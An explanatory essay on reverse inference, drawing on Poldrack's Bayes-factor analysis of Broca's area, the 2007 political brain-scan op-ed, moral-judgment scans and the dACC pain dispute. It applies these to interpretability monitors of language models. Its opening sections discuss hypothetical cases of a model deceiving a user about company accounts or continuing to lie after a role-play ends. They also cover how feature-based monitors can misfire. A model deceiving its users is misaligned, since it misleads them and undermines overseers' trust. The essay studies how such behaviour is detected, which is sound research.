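# Reverse inference: what neuroscience teaches about reading a system's function from its internal activity

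## What it means to infer a function from activity

Reverse inference means concluding, from activity in part of a system, that a particular process is under way. The term comes from neuroscience, where a researcher might see activity in a brain region that earlier studies connected with pain and conclude that the person in the scanner is in pain. People who study artificial neural networks now make the same kind of inference. Suppose the language model behind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is answering a question about a company's accounts, and a monitoring tool shows that an internal component labeled "deception" has become active. An observer concludes that the model is trying to deceive the person who asked.

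The observer may be right, but one would expect the same activity if the model had noticed something odd in the accounts, or if the question itself mentioned fraud. The choice between these readings matters in practice because developers would like to catch a misbehaving model by its internal activity before it does any damage. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the inner workings of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The monitoring methods they list include alarms that go off when an unexpected component becomes active, but they also note that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious.

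Neuroscientists have argued for decades about inferring a system's function from its activity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability went through similar stages. In both fields, researchers first discovered single units that respond to recognisable things, such as faces or objects, and only later worked out how to investigate what those units contribute to behaviour.

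### What researchers can measure in a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. Active neurons use energy, fresh blood flows towards them, and the scanner registers the change a few seconds later. The signal is therefore an indirect sign of activity. It is also coarse, since each small cube of tissue in the image contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Experimenters nearly always compare two conditions, such as reading words and looking at meaningless strings of letters, and report the places where the signal differs. "Region Z was active" therefore usually means that region Z was more active in one condition than in the other, and the result depends partly on the choice of comparison.

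Single-cell recording is more direct. The researcher places a thin electrode in or beside a neuron and records the neuron's electrical impulses with millisecond precision. The method reaches only a tiny share of the brain's cells, and because it requires surgery, most recordings come from animals.

Both methods are only observational. With lesions, researchers can instead see what happens when part of the brain is lost through a stroke, an injury or an operation. In animals, experimenters can also destroy or temporarily silence tissue. If a patient can no longer speak after losing a region, that region had something to do with speech. It is harder to establish exactly what the region did, partly because the remaining tissue adjusts to the loss.

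### What researchers can measure in a language model

A language model splits a text into words or parts of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each piece of text, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's activity, and each entry in the list is a unit. Researchers can read every unit exactly and repeat the same run as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

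Complete access to a network's units has not made them easy to interpret. One unit commonly responds to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons in animals do this too. The usual explanation is that a network holds more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that they treat as each standing for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units (for example, one up and another down by half as much), and the feature is active to the extent that the current activity contains the pattern.

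The main tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. The training rewards a close match with the original activity and penalises the use of many features at once. It doesn't specify which concepts to find, so the result is thousands or even millions of unnamed directions. Each one then needs a feature label, a short description that a language model usually writes from the examples that activate the feature most. The word "deception" in the opening case is such a label, and it summarises the texts that activate the feature.

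Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must predict the presence of a concept and changing that activity must affect the behaviour connected with the concept. Training an autoencoder does not test for this effect. Researchers have to intervene to test for it, and they commonly do so in three ways.

Ablation silences a part, typically by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and is the counterpart of a lesion. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) use it in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* to study models that write computer code. In one run, the model is about to write a C++ check for whether a word is a palindrome. In the other, it is about to write a Python check for repeated letters. The researchers copy the output of selected parts from the first run into the second. If the model then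 writes a palindrome check in Python, the copied activity carried the task but not the programming language. Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how its output changes. If adding the "deception" direction leads to more false answers, the experimenter has learned that the direction affects the model's answers, which observing the feature alone could not have shown.

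### Forward and reverse inference

In most experiments, researchers start with a mental process and measure the activity that accompanies it. For example, they give people sentences to read, assume that reading engages language processing, and record which brain regions become active. Forward inference means predicting which parts of a system will be active when a known process is engaged.

Reverse inference goes the other way, from brain activity to mental process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack described the form it typically takes in the discussion section of an imaging paper: area Z was active in our task, and in other studies area Z was active when process X was presumably at work, so our task engages process X. This argument would be logically valid only if area Z were active in process X and in nothing else.

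Poldrack illustrates the problem with the weather. Rain requires clouds, so someone who knows that it is raining can safely predict a cloudy sky, but clouds can appear without rain. How strongly clouds indicate rain depends on their selectivity, meaning how much more often they appear on rainy days than on dry ones, and on the base rate, meaning how often it rains. In his example, it rains on twenty days in a hundred, always from a cloudy sky, and thirty days are cloudy. A person who sees clouds should then expect rain two times out of three. If ninety days were cloudy, clouds would be almost useless as a sign, because the chance of rain on a cloudy day would be twenty in ninety, barely more than the twenty in a hundred for any day. The same calculation applies to brain regions, and Poldrack carried it out for Broca's area, a region long associated with language.

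The mistake also appears in the press. In 2011 the New York Times printed an opinion piece headlined "You love your iPhone. Literally", which based its claim on activity in the insula, a fold of the brain's cortex. Poldrack replied in a letter that 44 other neuroscientists signed. He wrote that insula activity could reflect any of several processes, and that in studies of decision making it is linked more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

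Reverse inference is still a reasonable way to arrive at a hypothesis, and Poldrack defended it in that role. Watching only a system's behaviour does not avoid the problem, because the same behaviour can also have different causes. A false answer about the accounts, for example, may come from an intention to mislead or from a misread table.

The observer in the opening case makes a reverse inference and then goes one step further. The feature's label is based on the observation that text about deception activates it. When the feature is active, the observer can therefore infer, with some probability, that the present text is about deception. But the observer concludes that the model is deceiving, which is a different process, and the label isn't based on any observations of models deceiving.

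### Four claims about an active part

An active feature can serve as evidence for conclusions of very different strength. In the accounts example they are, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The information is present. The model's activity contains something about deception that an outside reader can find.
2. The system uses it. The answer would come out differently if that information were missing.
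3. This part performs this function. The feature does a particular job, for instance tipping the choice from a true statement to a false one.
4. The system pursues this goal. The model is working towards a false belief in the mind of the person who asked.

Decoding is the standard evidence that information is present in a system's activity. Researchers record activity over many inputs and train a small program, called a probe, to predict some variable from it, such as whether a text contains a lie. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. A photograph of a crowd contains, in a sense, the number of people in it, but a program needs a lot of computation to extract that number. Similarly, when a powerful probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the answer was readily available in the activity or the probe computed it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend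 simple probes where possible. They also warn that a probe's failure does not prove the information absent.

To test whether the system uses the information, researchers ablate the feature, or patch in its activity from another run, and check whether the answer changes. A change means that the answer depended on something in that activity. If nothing changes, the system may still use the information, because a network may hold it in several places. A change can also mislead, because a strong push along one direction may disturb several features at once, and the output then changes for reasons that have little to do with the label.

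Showing that a system uses a part does not establish the part's function. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Suppose a model gives fewer false answers after someone ablates its "deception" feature. The feature may select false statements. Or it may only keep track of the topic, so that without it the model gives vague answers with fewer claims of any kind, including false ones. To decide between these explanations, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think the part performs and to derive from it what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. If the feature selects falsehoods, the model should still explain accounting fraud competently after the ablation. If the feature keeps track of the topic, those explanations should get worse too.

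The last claim on the list, about a goal, concerns the whole system, so it doesn't quite fit the list's order. A model might pursue a goal through many parts working together, with no single part identifiable as responsible. Conversely, a component might reliably produce false statements in a model that has no goal of producing them, for example because the training text repeated a common misconception.

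### Representing a goal and pursuing one

A system can represent a goal without pursuing it. A goal representation is an internal state that carries information about a goal, whether the goal is the system's own or someone else's. Goal pursuit is behaviour that is directed at an outcome, persists when circumstances change, and depends on an internal state representing that outcome.

Suppose a model reads a story in which a merchant sells a lame horse and assures the buyer that the animal is only tired. When asked why the merchant said this, the model answers that he wanted the buyer to think the horse was sound. To answer correctly, the model needs some representation in its activity of the merchant's aim and the false belief he hoped to produce. A feature for deception ought therefore to be active, even though the model is deceiving nobody. The same is true when a model warns a user about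 a fraudulent email or considers an instruction to be honest.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why a list of active concepts cannot settle such cases. Concepts combine into propositions, and the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A system can also hold the same proposition as a belief, as a goal, or as a supposition it is only considering. In the accounts example, the proposition that the reader will not find out about the loss could be the model's aim, its prediction about a badly written report, or its guess at what the finance director wanted, and a one-word label would cover all three.

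It is harder to say what pursuit adds. Sen Sharma and colleagues, drawing on Michael Bratman's philosophy of planning, call an internal state a goal only if the system commits to it before acting, can achieve it by different means as the environment requires, and maintains it while acting. On this account, a model that aimed to hide the loss would have decided to do so before it wrote the answer, and might move from leaving out a figure to changing the subject if the user pressed. But their notion of a goal covers the next step in a programming task that the user laid out in advance, so a state can meet all three conditions without being anything like a hidden aim.

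Not everyone agrees that a system's internal state matters to whether it has a goal. Daniel Dennett and John McCarthy, among others, have held that one may describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm if this helps explain and predict its behaviour. Others, such as Jerry Fodor, have argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Chalmers grants the thermostat a goal in an extended sense, and a representation of the temperature as well. An active "deception" feature is not enough by itself to show that a system has a goal of deceiving on either Dennett's or Fodor's view, because it supplies neither a pattern of behaviour nor a representation that functions as a goal.

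There is also no settled procedure for checking. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, meaning models that act in an environment over many steps. It studies a model that moves through a grid towards a target. The researchers compare the model's moves with the best possible ones, as evidence of whether it pursues the target, and decode roughly where the target lies from the model's activity, as evidence of whether it represents the target.

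Role-play shows how closely representing a goal can resemble pursuing it. Suppose a user asks a model to play a swindler, and for twenty exchanges the model lies in character, adapting its lies as the other character grows suspicious. This looks much like pursuing a goal of deception, but the user knows what is going on and believes nothing false. Then the user leaves the game and asks a plain question about a bank transfer. If the model answers truthfully, deception was the swindler's goal, not the model's. If it keeps lying and adapting its lies to what the user says, the observer has much stronger evidence that the model itself aims to deceive than the active feature provided.

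## Broca's area: how much activity there says about language

Broca's area lies low in the left frontal lobe. The French surgeon Paul Broca connected it with speech in the 1860s, and few brain regions have so firm a reputation for one function. If activity in any single region could show which mental process is under way, Broca's area would seem a good candidate. Poldrack used it in his 2006 paper to estimate how strongly activity there supports the inference that a person is processing language.

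Poldrack thought the three-step argument from an active area to a mental process had become an epidemic in the imaging literature. One of his examples is a study in which participants took part in an economic exchange and could punish anyone who cheated.

1. When the punishment was effective, the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, became active.
2. In other studies, the striatum was active when people presumably experienced reward.
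3. Therefore, the researchers concluded, punishing a cheat is rewarding.

Another group scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when the animals suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. They concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses similar reasoning to explain activity that nobody predicted.

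Logicians call the error affirming the consequent. Earlier studies support the claim that the striatum is active if a person experiences reward, but the researchers infer the reverse, that a person experiences reward if the striatum is active. An argument with this error can still make its conclusion more probable, and researchers can calculate by how much.

### Bayes' rule for a brain region

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence has come in. Let X stand for "the process is under way" and Z for "the region is active". The rule is then:

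P(X given Z) = P(Z given X) × P(X) / [P(Z given X) × P(X) + P(Z given not X) × P(not X)]

- P(X given Z) is the posterior, the probability that the process is under way once the observer has seen the activity. A reverse inference is a claim about this number.
- P(X) is the prior, the probability that the process was under way before anyone looked at the scan. It depends on the task. A person reading aloud is almost certainly processing language, and a person looking at a flashing light may not be.
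- P(Z given X) is the rate at which the region is active when the process is under way. Ordinary imaging experiments estimate it, because they set a known task and record what happens.
- P(Z given not X) is the rate at which the region is active when the process is absent. A single experiment rarely supplies it, since it requires results from many unrelated tasks.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which here is P(Z given X) divided by P(Z given not X) and therefore measures the region's selectivity. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 as moderate, and one above 10 as strong.

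### The count for Broca's area

To estimate the two rates, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. In September 2005 it held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that an earlier experiment had found active when people processed either the sound or the meaning of words, and placed a cube 20 mm wide around it. He then sorted all the comparisons by whether they reported activity inside the cube and whether the database classed them as language studies.

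| | Language | Not language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

Language comparisons activated the region in 166 of 869 cases, a rate of 0.19. Other comparisons did so in 199 of 2,353 cases, a rate of 0.085. Dividing the unrounded rates gives a Bayes factor of 2.26, which Poldrack reports as 2.3. A Bayes factor of this size is weak evidence on Jeffreys' scale. If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 0.5, activation in the region raises it to 0.69.

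The rate of 0.19 may look low for a language region. One likely reason is that each entry compares two conditions. If an experimenter contrasts easy sentences with hard ones, both conditions involve language and much of the shared activity cancels out. For the same reason, inactivity in the region is only weak evidence against language. The cube was inactive in 81 per cent of language comparisons and 92 per cent of other comparisons, so finding it inactive multiplies the odds of language by 0.88. An observer who had put the probability of language at 0.50 would lower it only to 0.47.

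The result depends heavily on the prior of 0.5, which Poldrack chose as an example. Language studies make up 869 of the 3,222 comparisons, a base rate of 0.27, and using that as the prior lowers the posterior to 0.45. The table's top row gives the same figure, since 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the region concerned language. Knowing only that a comparison in BrainMap activated Broca's area, one should therefore have thought it slightly more likely than not that the comparison did not concern language.

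The base rate in a database reflects what researchers chose to study, so it is not a natural prior for any particular experiment. Poldrack thought the prior would usually be low, because researchers tend to make reverse inferences about processes that their task does not directly manipulate. With a prior of 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 1:4, and the posterior is 0.20. The activity doubles the probability, but language processing is still much less likely than not. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a Bayes factor of 81. Six independent findings as strong as this one would be enough, but findings from regions of one brain, scanned during one task, are rarely independent.

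### Smaller regions and broader names

Poldrack also chose the width of the cube. When he repeated the search with three other widths around the same point, the Bayes factor fell as the cube grew. The table below applies his factors to the three priors, using the unrounded 2.26 for the 20 mm cube.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior, prior 0.1 | Posterior, prior 0.27 | Posterior, prior 0.5 |
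|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

A large cube includes neighbouring tissue with other functions, which dilutes any selectivity at the centre. Researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean a part of the gyrus called the pars triangularis, and Poldrack notes that one standard atlas gives it a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimetres. That is roughly a 28 mm cube, which falls between the two weakest rows. He recommends smaller regions for this reason. They do improve selectivity, but a 4 mm cube contains fewer reported activations than the 20 mm cube around it, so the estimate of 4.5 is less certain, and it is only moderate evidence in any case.

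Poldrack considered the database's vocabulary a more serious limitation. BrainMap sorted studies of cognition under broad headings such as attention, memory, reasoning and language, with a few subdivisions, including syntax and speech. Researchers who make a reverse inference usually want to identify a narrower process, such as choosing between competing meanings of a word, and a Bayes factor for "language" does not transfer to it. He called for a cognitive ontology, an agreed and detailed catalogue of mental processes, modeled on the one geneticists had built for gene functions.

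The broad headings can distort the count in either direction. People who memorise a list of digits often repeat them silently in words, yet a memory study falls in the "not language" column. If many of the 199 cases were like this, the table understates how selective the region is for language. But a study classed under language may have activated the region through some other demand of the task, such as holding a long sentence in mind. The comparisons are also not independent, since the average paper contributed more than four. The figure of 2.3 is best taken as a rough estimate, and Poldrack offered it as a proof of concept.

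### Reading voters' feelings from scans

The following year the practice reached a large audience. In November 2007 the New York Times published *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, an opinion article by Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007) on the coming presidential election. The group had scanned 20 swing voters, ten men and ten women, while they looked at photographs of the candidates, then excerpts from speeches, then the photographs again. The voters rated the candidates from 0 to 10 before and after the scan.

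The article inferred voters' feelings from activity in particular brain regions. Photographs of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, a small structure in the temporal lobe, which the writers interpreted as anxiety. Voters who had rated John Edwards low showed activity in the insula, which the writers interpreted as disgust. Voters who disliked Hillary Clinton showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the writers thought these voters seemed to be fighting unacknowledged impulses to like her. Photographs of Fred Thompson produced activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which contains Broca's area, and the writers interpreted this as empathy. The voters' questionnaires showed no special connection with Thompson, but the writers still suggested that he might gain an advantage as people saw more of him.

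Three days later the newspaper printed a reply, *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), signed by 17 people, including Poldrack. They wrote that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, and that the amygdala, for instance, also responds to arousal and to positive emotions. They also objected that the results had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to check its conclusions.

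The neuroscientist Martha Farah had already responded in a blog post, *This is Your Brain on Politics (Farah Guest Post)* (Farah, 2007). She saw no reason to suspect the image processing and thought scans might one day measure political attitudes, but she doubted the interpretation. Activity in the insula may accompany disgust, but also pain, other bodily sensations or a sense of unfairness, and activity in the amygdala may accompany anger, happiness or sexual excitement. She compared the spots on a brain image to tea leaves. The article also drew its conclusions from many subsets of the data, separating men from women, photographs from video and early scans from late ones. With that many subsets, some will show an interpretable pattern by chance.

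The signatories objected that nobody can *definitively* determine a feeling from activity in one region. The scans may still have made some feelings more likely than others, but the article gave neither of the two rates a reader would need to calculate how much more likely. Where the scan and the questionnaire disagreed about Thompson, the writers trusted the scan. Farah proposed that the group test its method by scanning people whose attitudes to a set of well-known figures were beyond dispute, then interpreting the scans without knowing which figure or which person each one showed. The rate of correct answers would measure how well the method worked.

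The writers reported that Barack Obama and John McCain had provoked no powerful reactions, but a year later the two men were the general election candidates. This is a much cruder check. It doesn't support the method, but it doesn't refute it either, because only 20 voters were scanned, more than a year before the vote.

### Defences of reverse inference

By the early 2010s, reviewers were rejecting arguments as instances of "the reverse inference fallacy", and Poldrack was unhappy about it. He and Anthony Wagner had defended a version of the method in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004). They reviewed evidence that processing the sounds of words is associated with activity in different parts of the left prefrontal cortex than processing their meanings. Poldrack and Wagner argued that when researchers know a structure that well, activity in it can serve as a marker of the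 process.

In a paper published online in January 2013, the psychologist Florian Hutzler developed this idea into a general defence of reverse inference. Poldrack's calculation accounts for the task in the prior. Hutzler argued that the two rates should also depend on the task, so that they measure how often the region is active with and without the process *among studies that used this task*. Suppose that, across all of psychology, a region is active twice as often when people sound out words as when they do not. Among studies in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word, it may be active six times as often when they sound out words, because most of the other processes that activate the region play no part in that task. The Bayes factor would then rise from 2 to 6, and the same activity would be moderate rather than weak evidence that people were sounding out words.

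In his reply, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) did not dispute the analysis but objected that it describes a situation researchers are seldom in. In practice, he wrote, the inference is "almost always used in task domains where one doesn't know what to expect". The election article, for example, could not have drawn on studies of how the amygdala responds to photographs of politicians in voters known to be anxious about them, because hardly any existed. Hutzler's method works when there are already many studies of the same task, which is when researchers have the least need to guess.

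The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) proposed making reverse inferences without priors, by comparing the likelihoods of two hypotheses, meaning how probable each makes the observed activity. If Broca's area were active in 19 per cent of language comparisons and 5 per cent of music comparisons, activity there would favour language over music by nearly 4 to 1. If it were also active in 19 per cent of working-memory comparisons, the same activity would not favour language over working memory. (The figures for music and working memory are invented.) An advantage of this method is that researchers must name the alternative they are ruling out. For the election scans, they would have had to compare anxiety with, say, excitement, and it is far from clear that the amygdala distinguishes between them.

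Comparing hypotheses this way supports a weaker conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 4 shows that the activity fits language better than music, but both may be unlikely descriptions of what the participant was doing. Estimating the probability that the participant was processing language still requires a prior. The comparison also covers only the hypotheses that researchers thought to include.

Other researchers have tried to improve selectivity by changing either the part of the brain they examine or how they describe the process. Some look at networks of regions or fine patterns of activity, hoping these will be more specific than single areas. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested describing functions more abstractly. One area on the underside of the temporal lobe is active in so many kinds of task that they assigned it the general job of "sensorimotor integration". The philosopher Colin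 Klein doubts that labels this abstract will interest anyone who studies cognition. He would let a region's function vary with its context, so that the same area may do one job during reading and another during movement. This is somewhat like Hutzler's proposal and has the same drawback, that researchers must know a good deal about the context of the activity before they can interpret it.

Henson (2006), in a companion paper to Poldrack's, described a way to use scans without inferring a process from activity in a region. Psychologists disagree about whether recognising a word from a list involves one memory process or two. In the experiments he discusses, participants report whether they remember studying each word they recognise or merely know that it was on the list. If different regions respond for the two kinds of report, rather than one region responding more strongly for one of them,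 this counts in favour of two processes, and the researcher doesn't need to know what either region does. Henson's method assumes that one process would not produce two such different patterns, and it cannot identify the two processes.

More recently, *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Calzavarini and Cevolani, separated two uses of reverse inference that earlier authors had conflated. Both are forms of abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Weak abduction proposes hypotheses for further study, while strong abduction presents the best available explanation as one to accept. Most criticism of reverse inference concerns the strong form, and Calzavarini and Cevolani think scepticism about it has spread to the weak form without good reason.

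Their example of a productive weak inference also comes from BrainMap. Sarah Genon and colleagues searched the database for tasks that activate one small part of the left dorsal premotor cortex, an area usually connected with planning movement. They found tasks involving long-term memory, imagining objects and scenes, and deception. They looked for what these tasks have in common and suggested that the area processes sequences, rather than that it is for deception. Later experiments can test this hypothesis. Poldrack's calculation doesn't rule out this use of reverse inference, because a Bayes factor of 2 can be very useful to a researcher choosing what to study next.

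Calzavarini and Cevolani also point out that researchers measure the strength of a reverse inference in two ways that can disagree. The posterior is the probability of the process after the scan, and the Bayes factor measures how much evidence the scan added. Suppose a participant reads aloud, so the prior for language is 0.95, and Broca's area is not active. By Poldrack's counts, the posterior is still 0.94. The participant is almost certainly using language, even though the scan is slight evidence against it. Reporting only the posterior can make a scan seem to have established something that was obvious from the task. The distinction matters for Neurosynth, the automated successor to Poldrack's search, because Neurosynth has been central to later disputes about single regions.

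### A moral theory and its scans

Researchers still make reverse inferences despite these warnings. Jack, Passarelli and Boyatzis (2023), in *When fixing problems kills personal development*, scanned young adults during simulated coaching sessions that directed attention either to the person they wanted to be or to the person they were. Participants also viewed large letters made up of small ones and attended either to the whole or to the parts. The two pairs of tasks produced overlapping activity, especially in areas that earlier work had linked with resolving conflicts of attention. The researchers called this "compelling biological evidence" that the two ways of thinking about oneself conflict. Measuring both kinds of task in one study is better than searching old papers for a match. But inferring conflict from shared activity is the kind of reverse inference Poldrack described, and its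 strength depends on how often those areas are active without conflict. A shift between broad and narrow attention, for instance, might also produce the overlap.

A more influential case is the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which Joshua Greene and colleagues began to develop in 2001. They gave people in a scanner two kinds of dilemma. In the typical impersonal dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the typical personal one, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People approve of pulling the lever more often than pushing the man. Greene and colleagues predicted that the personal dilemmas would engage emotion, and they found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, areas that other studies had linked to emotion. Areas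 linked to working memory were more active during the impersonal dilemmas. The theory that developed from these results holds that a fast emotional process tends to make people reject the harmful act, while a slower, deliberate one adds up the lives saved.

Poldrack mentioned this study in 2006 as an example of reverse inference with additional support. People who judged the push acceptable took longer to answer than people who judged it unacceptable, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. Such behavioural evidence raises the prior for emotion, so the conclusion depends less on the scan. He added that the interpretation of the response times must itself be plausible.

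Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, reviewed the evidence and found that later research supported little of it. Researchers now group the supposed emotion areas under the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when people have no task. According to one recent study, activity in that network follows the amount of detail a person is holding in mind and has little to do with the emotional tone of the experience. If this is right, a story about pushing a man off a bridge might activate the network simply because it is vivid. Quinlan and Cohen add that the 2001 scans compared dilemmas with each other, not people who approved of the act with people who disapproved, so the scans could not show that each answer came from its own process.

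They also object to how the theory's defenders handled awkward results. In a later study by Greene's group, activity in an area linked with emotion predicted approval of the harmful act, the opposite of what the simple version of the theory implies. The group replied that emotion and cognition were less neatly divided than they had first suggested. Another team then tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients approved of pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Critics argued that the damage was in the region the theory linked to deliberate reasoning, so the patients should have approved less often. Greene replied that the damage had removed the emotional reaction and left the reasoning intact.

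Quinlan and Cohen think the dual-process theory can accommodate any result. This seems too harsh on the patient data, which do not depend on reverse inference and fit an emotional contribution to the judgment, at least if Greene is right about what the damage removed. Their criticism of the scans is stronger. Most readers would already have expected the thought of pushing a man to his death to be upsetting, so most of their high confidence that emotion is involved predates the scans. The dual-process theory also claims that two separate processes compete and that each favours its own answer, and a difference in activity between two kinds of story is only weak evidence for that.

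The same difficulty affects the theory's account of competition. When difficult personal dilemmas produced activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, Greene's group took it as a sign that the two processes were in conflict, since other researchers had proposed that the region monitors conflict. Greene's group set aside another proposal, that the region detects errors, because they held that an answer to a moral dilemma cannot be an error. Quinlan and Cohen disagree, because someone trying to save the most lives can miscalculate, and a brain that checks for such mistakes would show the same activity.

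## The anterior cingulate cortex: a dispute over whether activity there means pain

By 2015 researchers could repeat Poldrack's count for any point in the brain, using a free database called Neurosynth. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, the psychologists Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used it to study the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere, just above the fibres that connect the two. So many tasks activate the dACC that researchers have credited it with pain, emotion, working memory, detecting conflict between competing responses, and detecting whatever stands out and demands attention (salience). They concluded that pain best describes its function. Tal Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, replied in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* that the database could not support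 this conclusion.

Lieberman and Eisenberger already had a stake in the question. In 2003 they reported activity in what they took to be the dACC when people experienced social exclusion, and inferred that social and physical pain share brain mechanisms. The strength of that inference depends on how well dACC activity indicates pain.

### How Neurosynth works

Neurosynth's software extracts the coordinates of activation peaks from the tables of each published fMRI paper and converts them to positions in a standard brain, according to *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis of Human Medial Frontal Cortex Reveals Tripartite Functional Organization* (de la Vega, Chang and colleagues, 2016). It also extracts the frequency of every word in the abstract. The database can grow quickly because nobody has to sort the papers by topic, which staff did for BrainMap, the database Poldrack used. The version that de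 la Vega and colleagues used held 9,721 studies and about 350,000 peaks.

The software combines the two kinds of data into maps. A forward map for "pain" shows how often studies that use the word report activity at each location. A reverse map shows, for each location, the probability that a study reporting activity there uses the word. The calculation for the reverse map is the one Poldrack made for Broca's area, except that Neurosynth sets the prior to 0.50 for every term. Because the prior odds are then 1 to 1, a posterior of 0.80 means a Bayes factor of 4.

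The maps on the Neurosynth website show a different number, the Z-score, which measures how surprising the association between word and location would be if the two were unrelated. Lieberman and Eisenberger reported both posteriors and Z-scores, but based their statistical tests on the Z-scores.

### The evidence for pain

Lieberman and Eisenberger searched 10,903 studies for 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience. In the forward maps, every term was associated with some activity in the dACC, as the earlier literature suggested. In the reverse maps, only those for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered the dACC broadly. The maps for the conflict terms showed activity mostly above it, in the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area, which are usually associated with movement.

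They then placed eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC and compared four terms at each one. The database held 410 studies for "pain", 531 for "executive", 246 for "conflict" and 222 for "salience". "Pain" had a statistically reliable association with activity at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. When they ranked all the psychological terms in the database by Z-score, "pain" came first at six points and second at another. At the eighth point, "chronic pain" came first, but "pain" was not in the top twenty.

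Lieberman and Eisenberger also suggested that some researchers had mislocated the dACC. The forward map for the term "dACC" peaks in the supplementary motor area, so papers about the dACC may often report activity just outside it. Yarkoni admitted that he had mislabelled the region in the 2011 paper that introduced Neurosynth. But he pointed out that the peak in Lieberman and Eisenberger's 2003 study was also too high, at a point where Neurosynth's top terms concern movement and "pain" has no significant association. If they are right about the anatomy, their own earlier inference about social pain is weaker.

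### A count by hand

Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Yarkoni and six colleagues replied in a letter, *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They chose one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain and looked up the 647 studies in Neurosynth that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and sorted them by topic.

Only 12 per cent of the 240 studies were about pain. Half were about cognition, 20 per cent about social and emotional processes, and 19 per cent about bodily sensations, including pain and touch. The rest were hard to classify or irrelevant. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, reports that 19 per cent were about attention, 12 per cent each about emotion and memory, and 8 per cent about language. Assuming that activity at this point meant pain would therefore have been wrong for seven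 studies in eight.

The first 240 studies are not a random sample of the 647, and one laboratory did the sorting. But the share of studies about pain would have to be several times larger before pain became the most likely topic by a clear margin over cognition as a whole.

### How one dataset gives both results

The 12 per cent is compatible with the high posteriors for pain, which assume an even prior. At one point in the dACC, Neurosynth gives "pain" a posterior of 0.82, which with that prior means a Bayes factor of 0.82 divided by 0.18, or about 4.6. However, "pain" is a term in only 410 of the 10,903 studies, a base rate of 0.038, or odds of 410 to 10,493. Multiplying these odds by 4.6 gives about 0.18, a probability of 0.15. The two calculations use the same evidence from the scan and differ only in the prior.

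The calculation can also start from the critics' count. Suppose that 12 per cent of all 647 studies, or about 78, are about pain. If the 410 studies that Neurosynth lists for "pain" are a fair count of all its pain studies, then 19 per cent of pain studies report activity near this point, compared with only about 5 per cent of other studies. The Bayes factor is 3.5, and with an even prior the posterior is 0.78. This estimate is rough because it combines a count of topics with a count of words, but the critics' own figures suggest that activity at this point is moderate evidence for pain.

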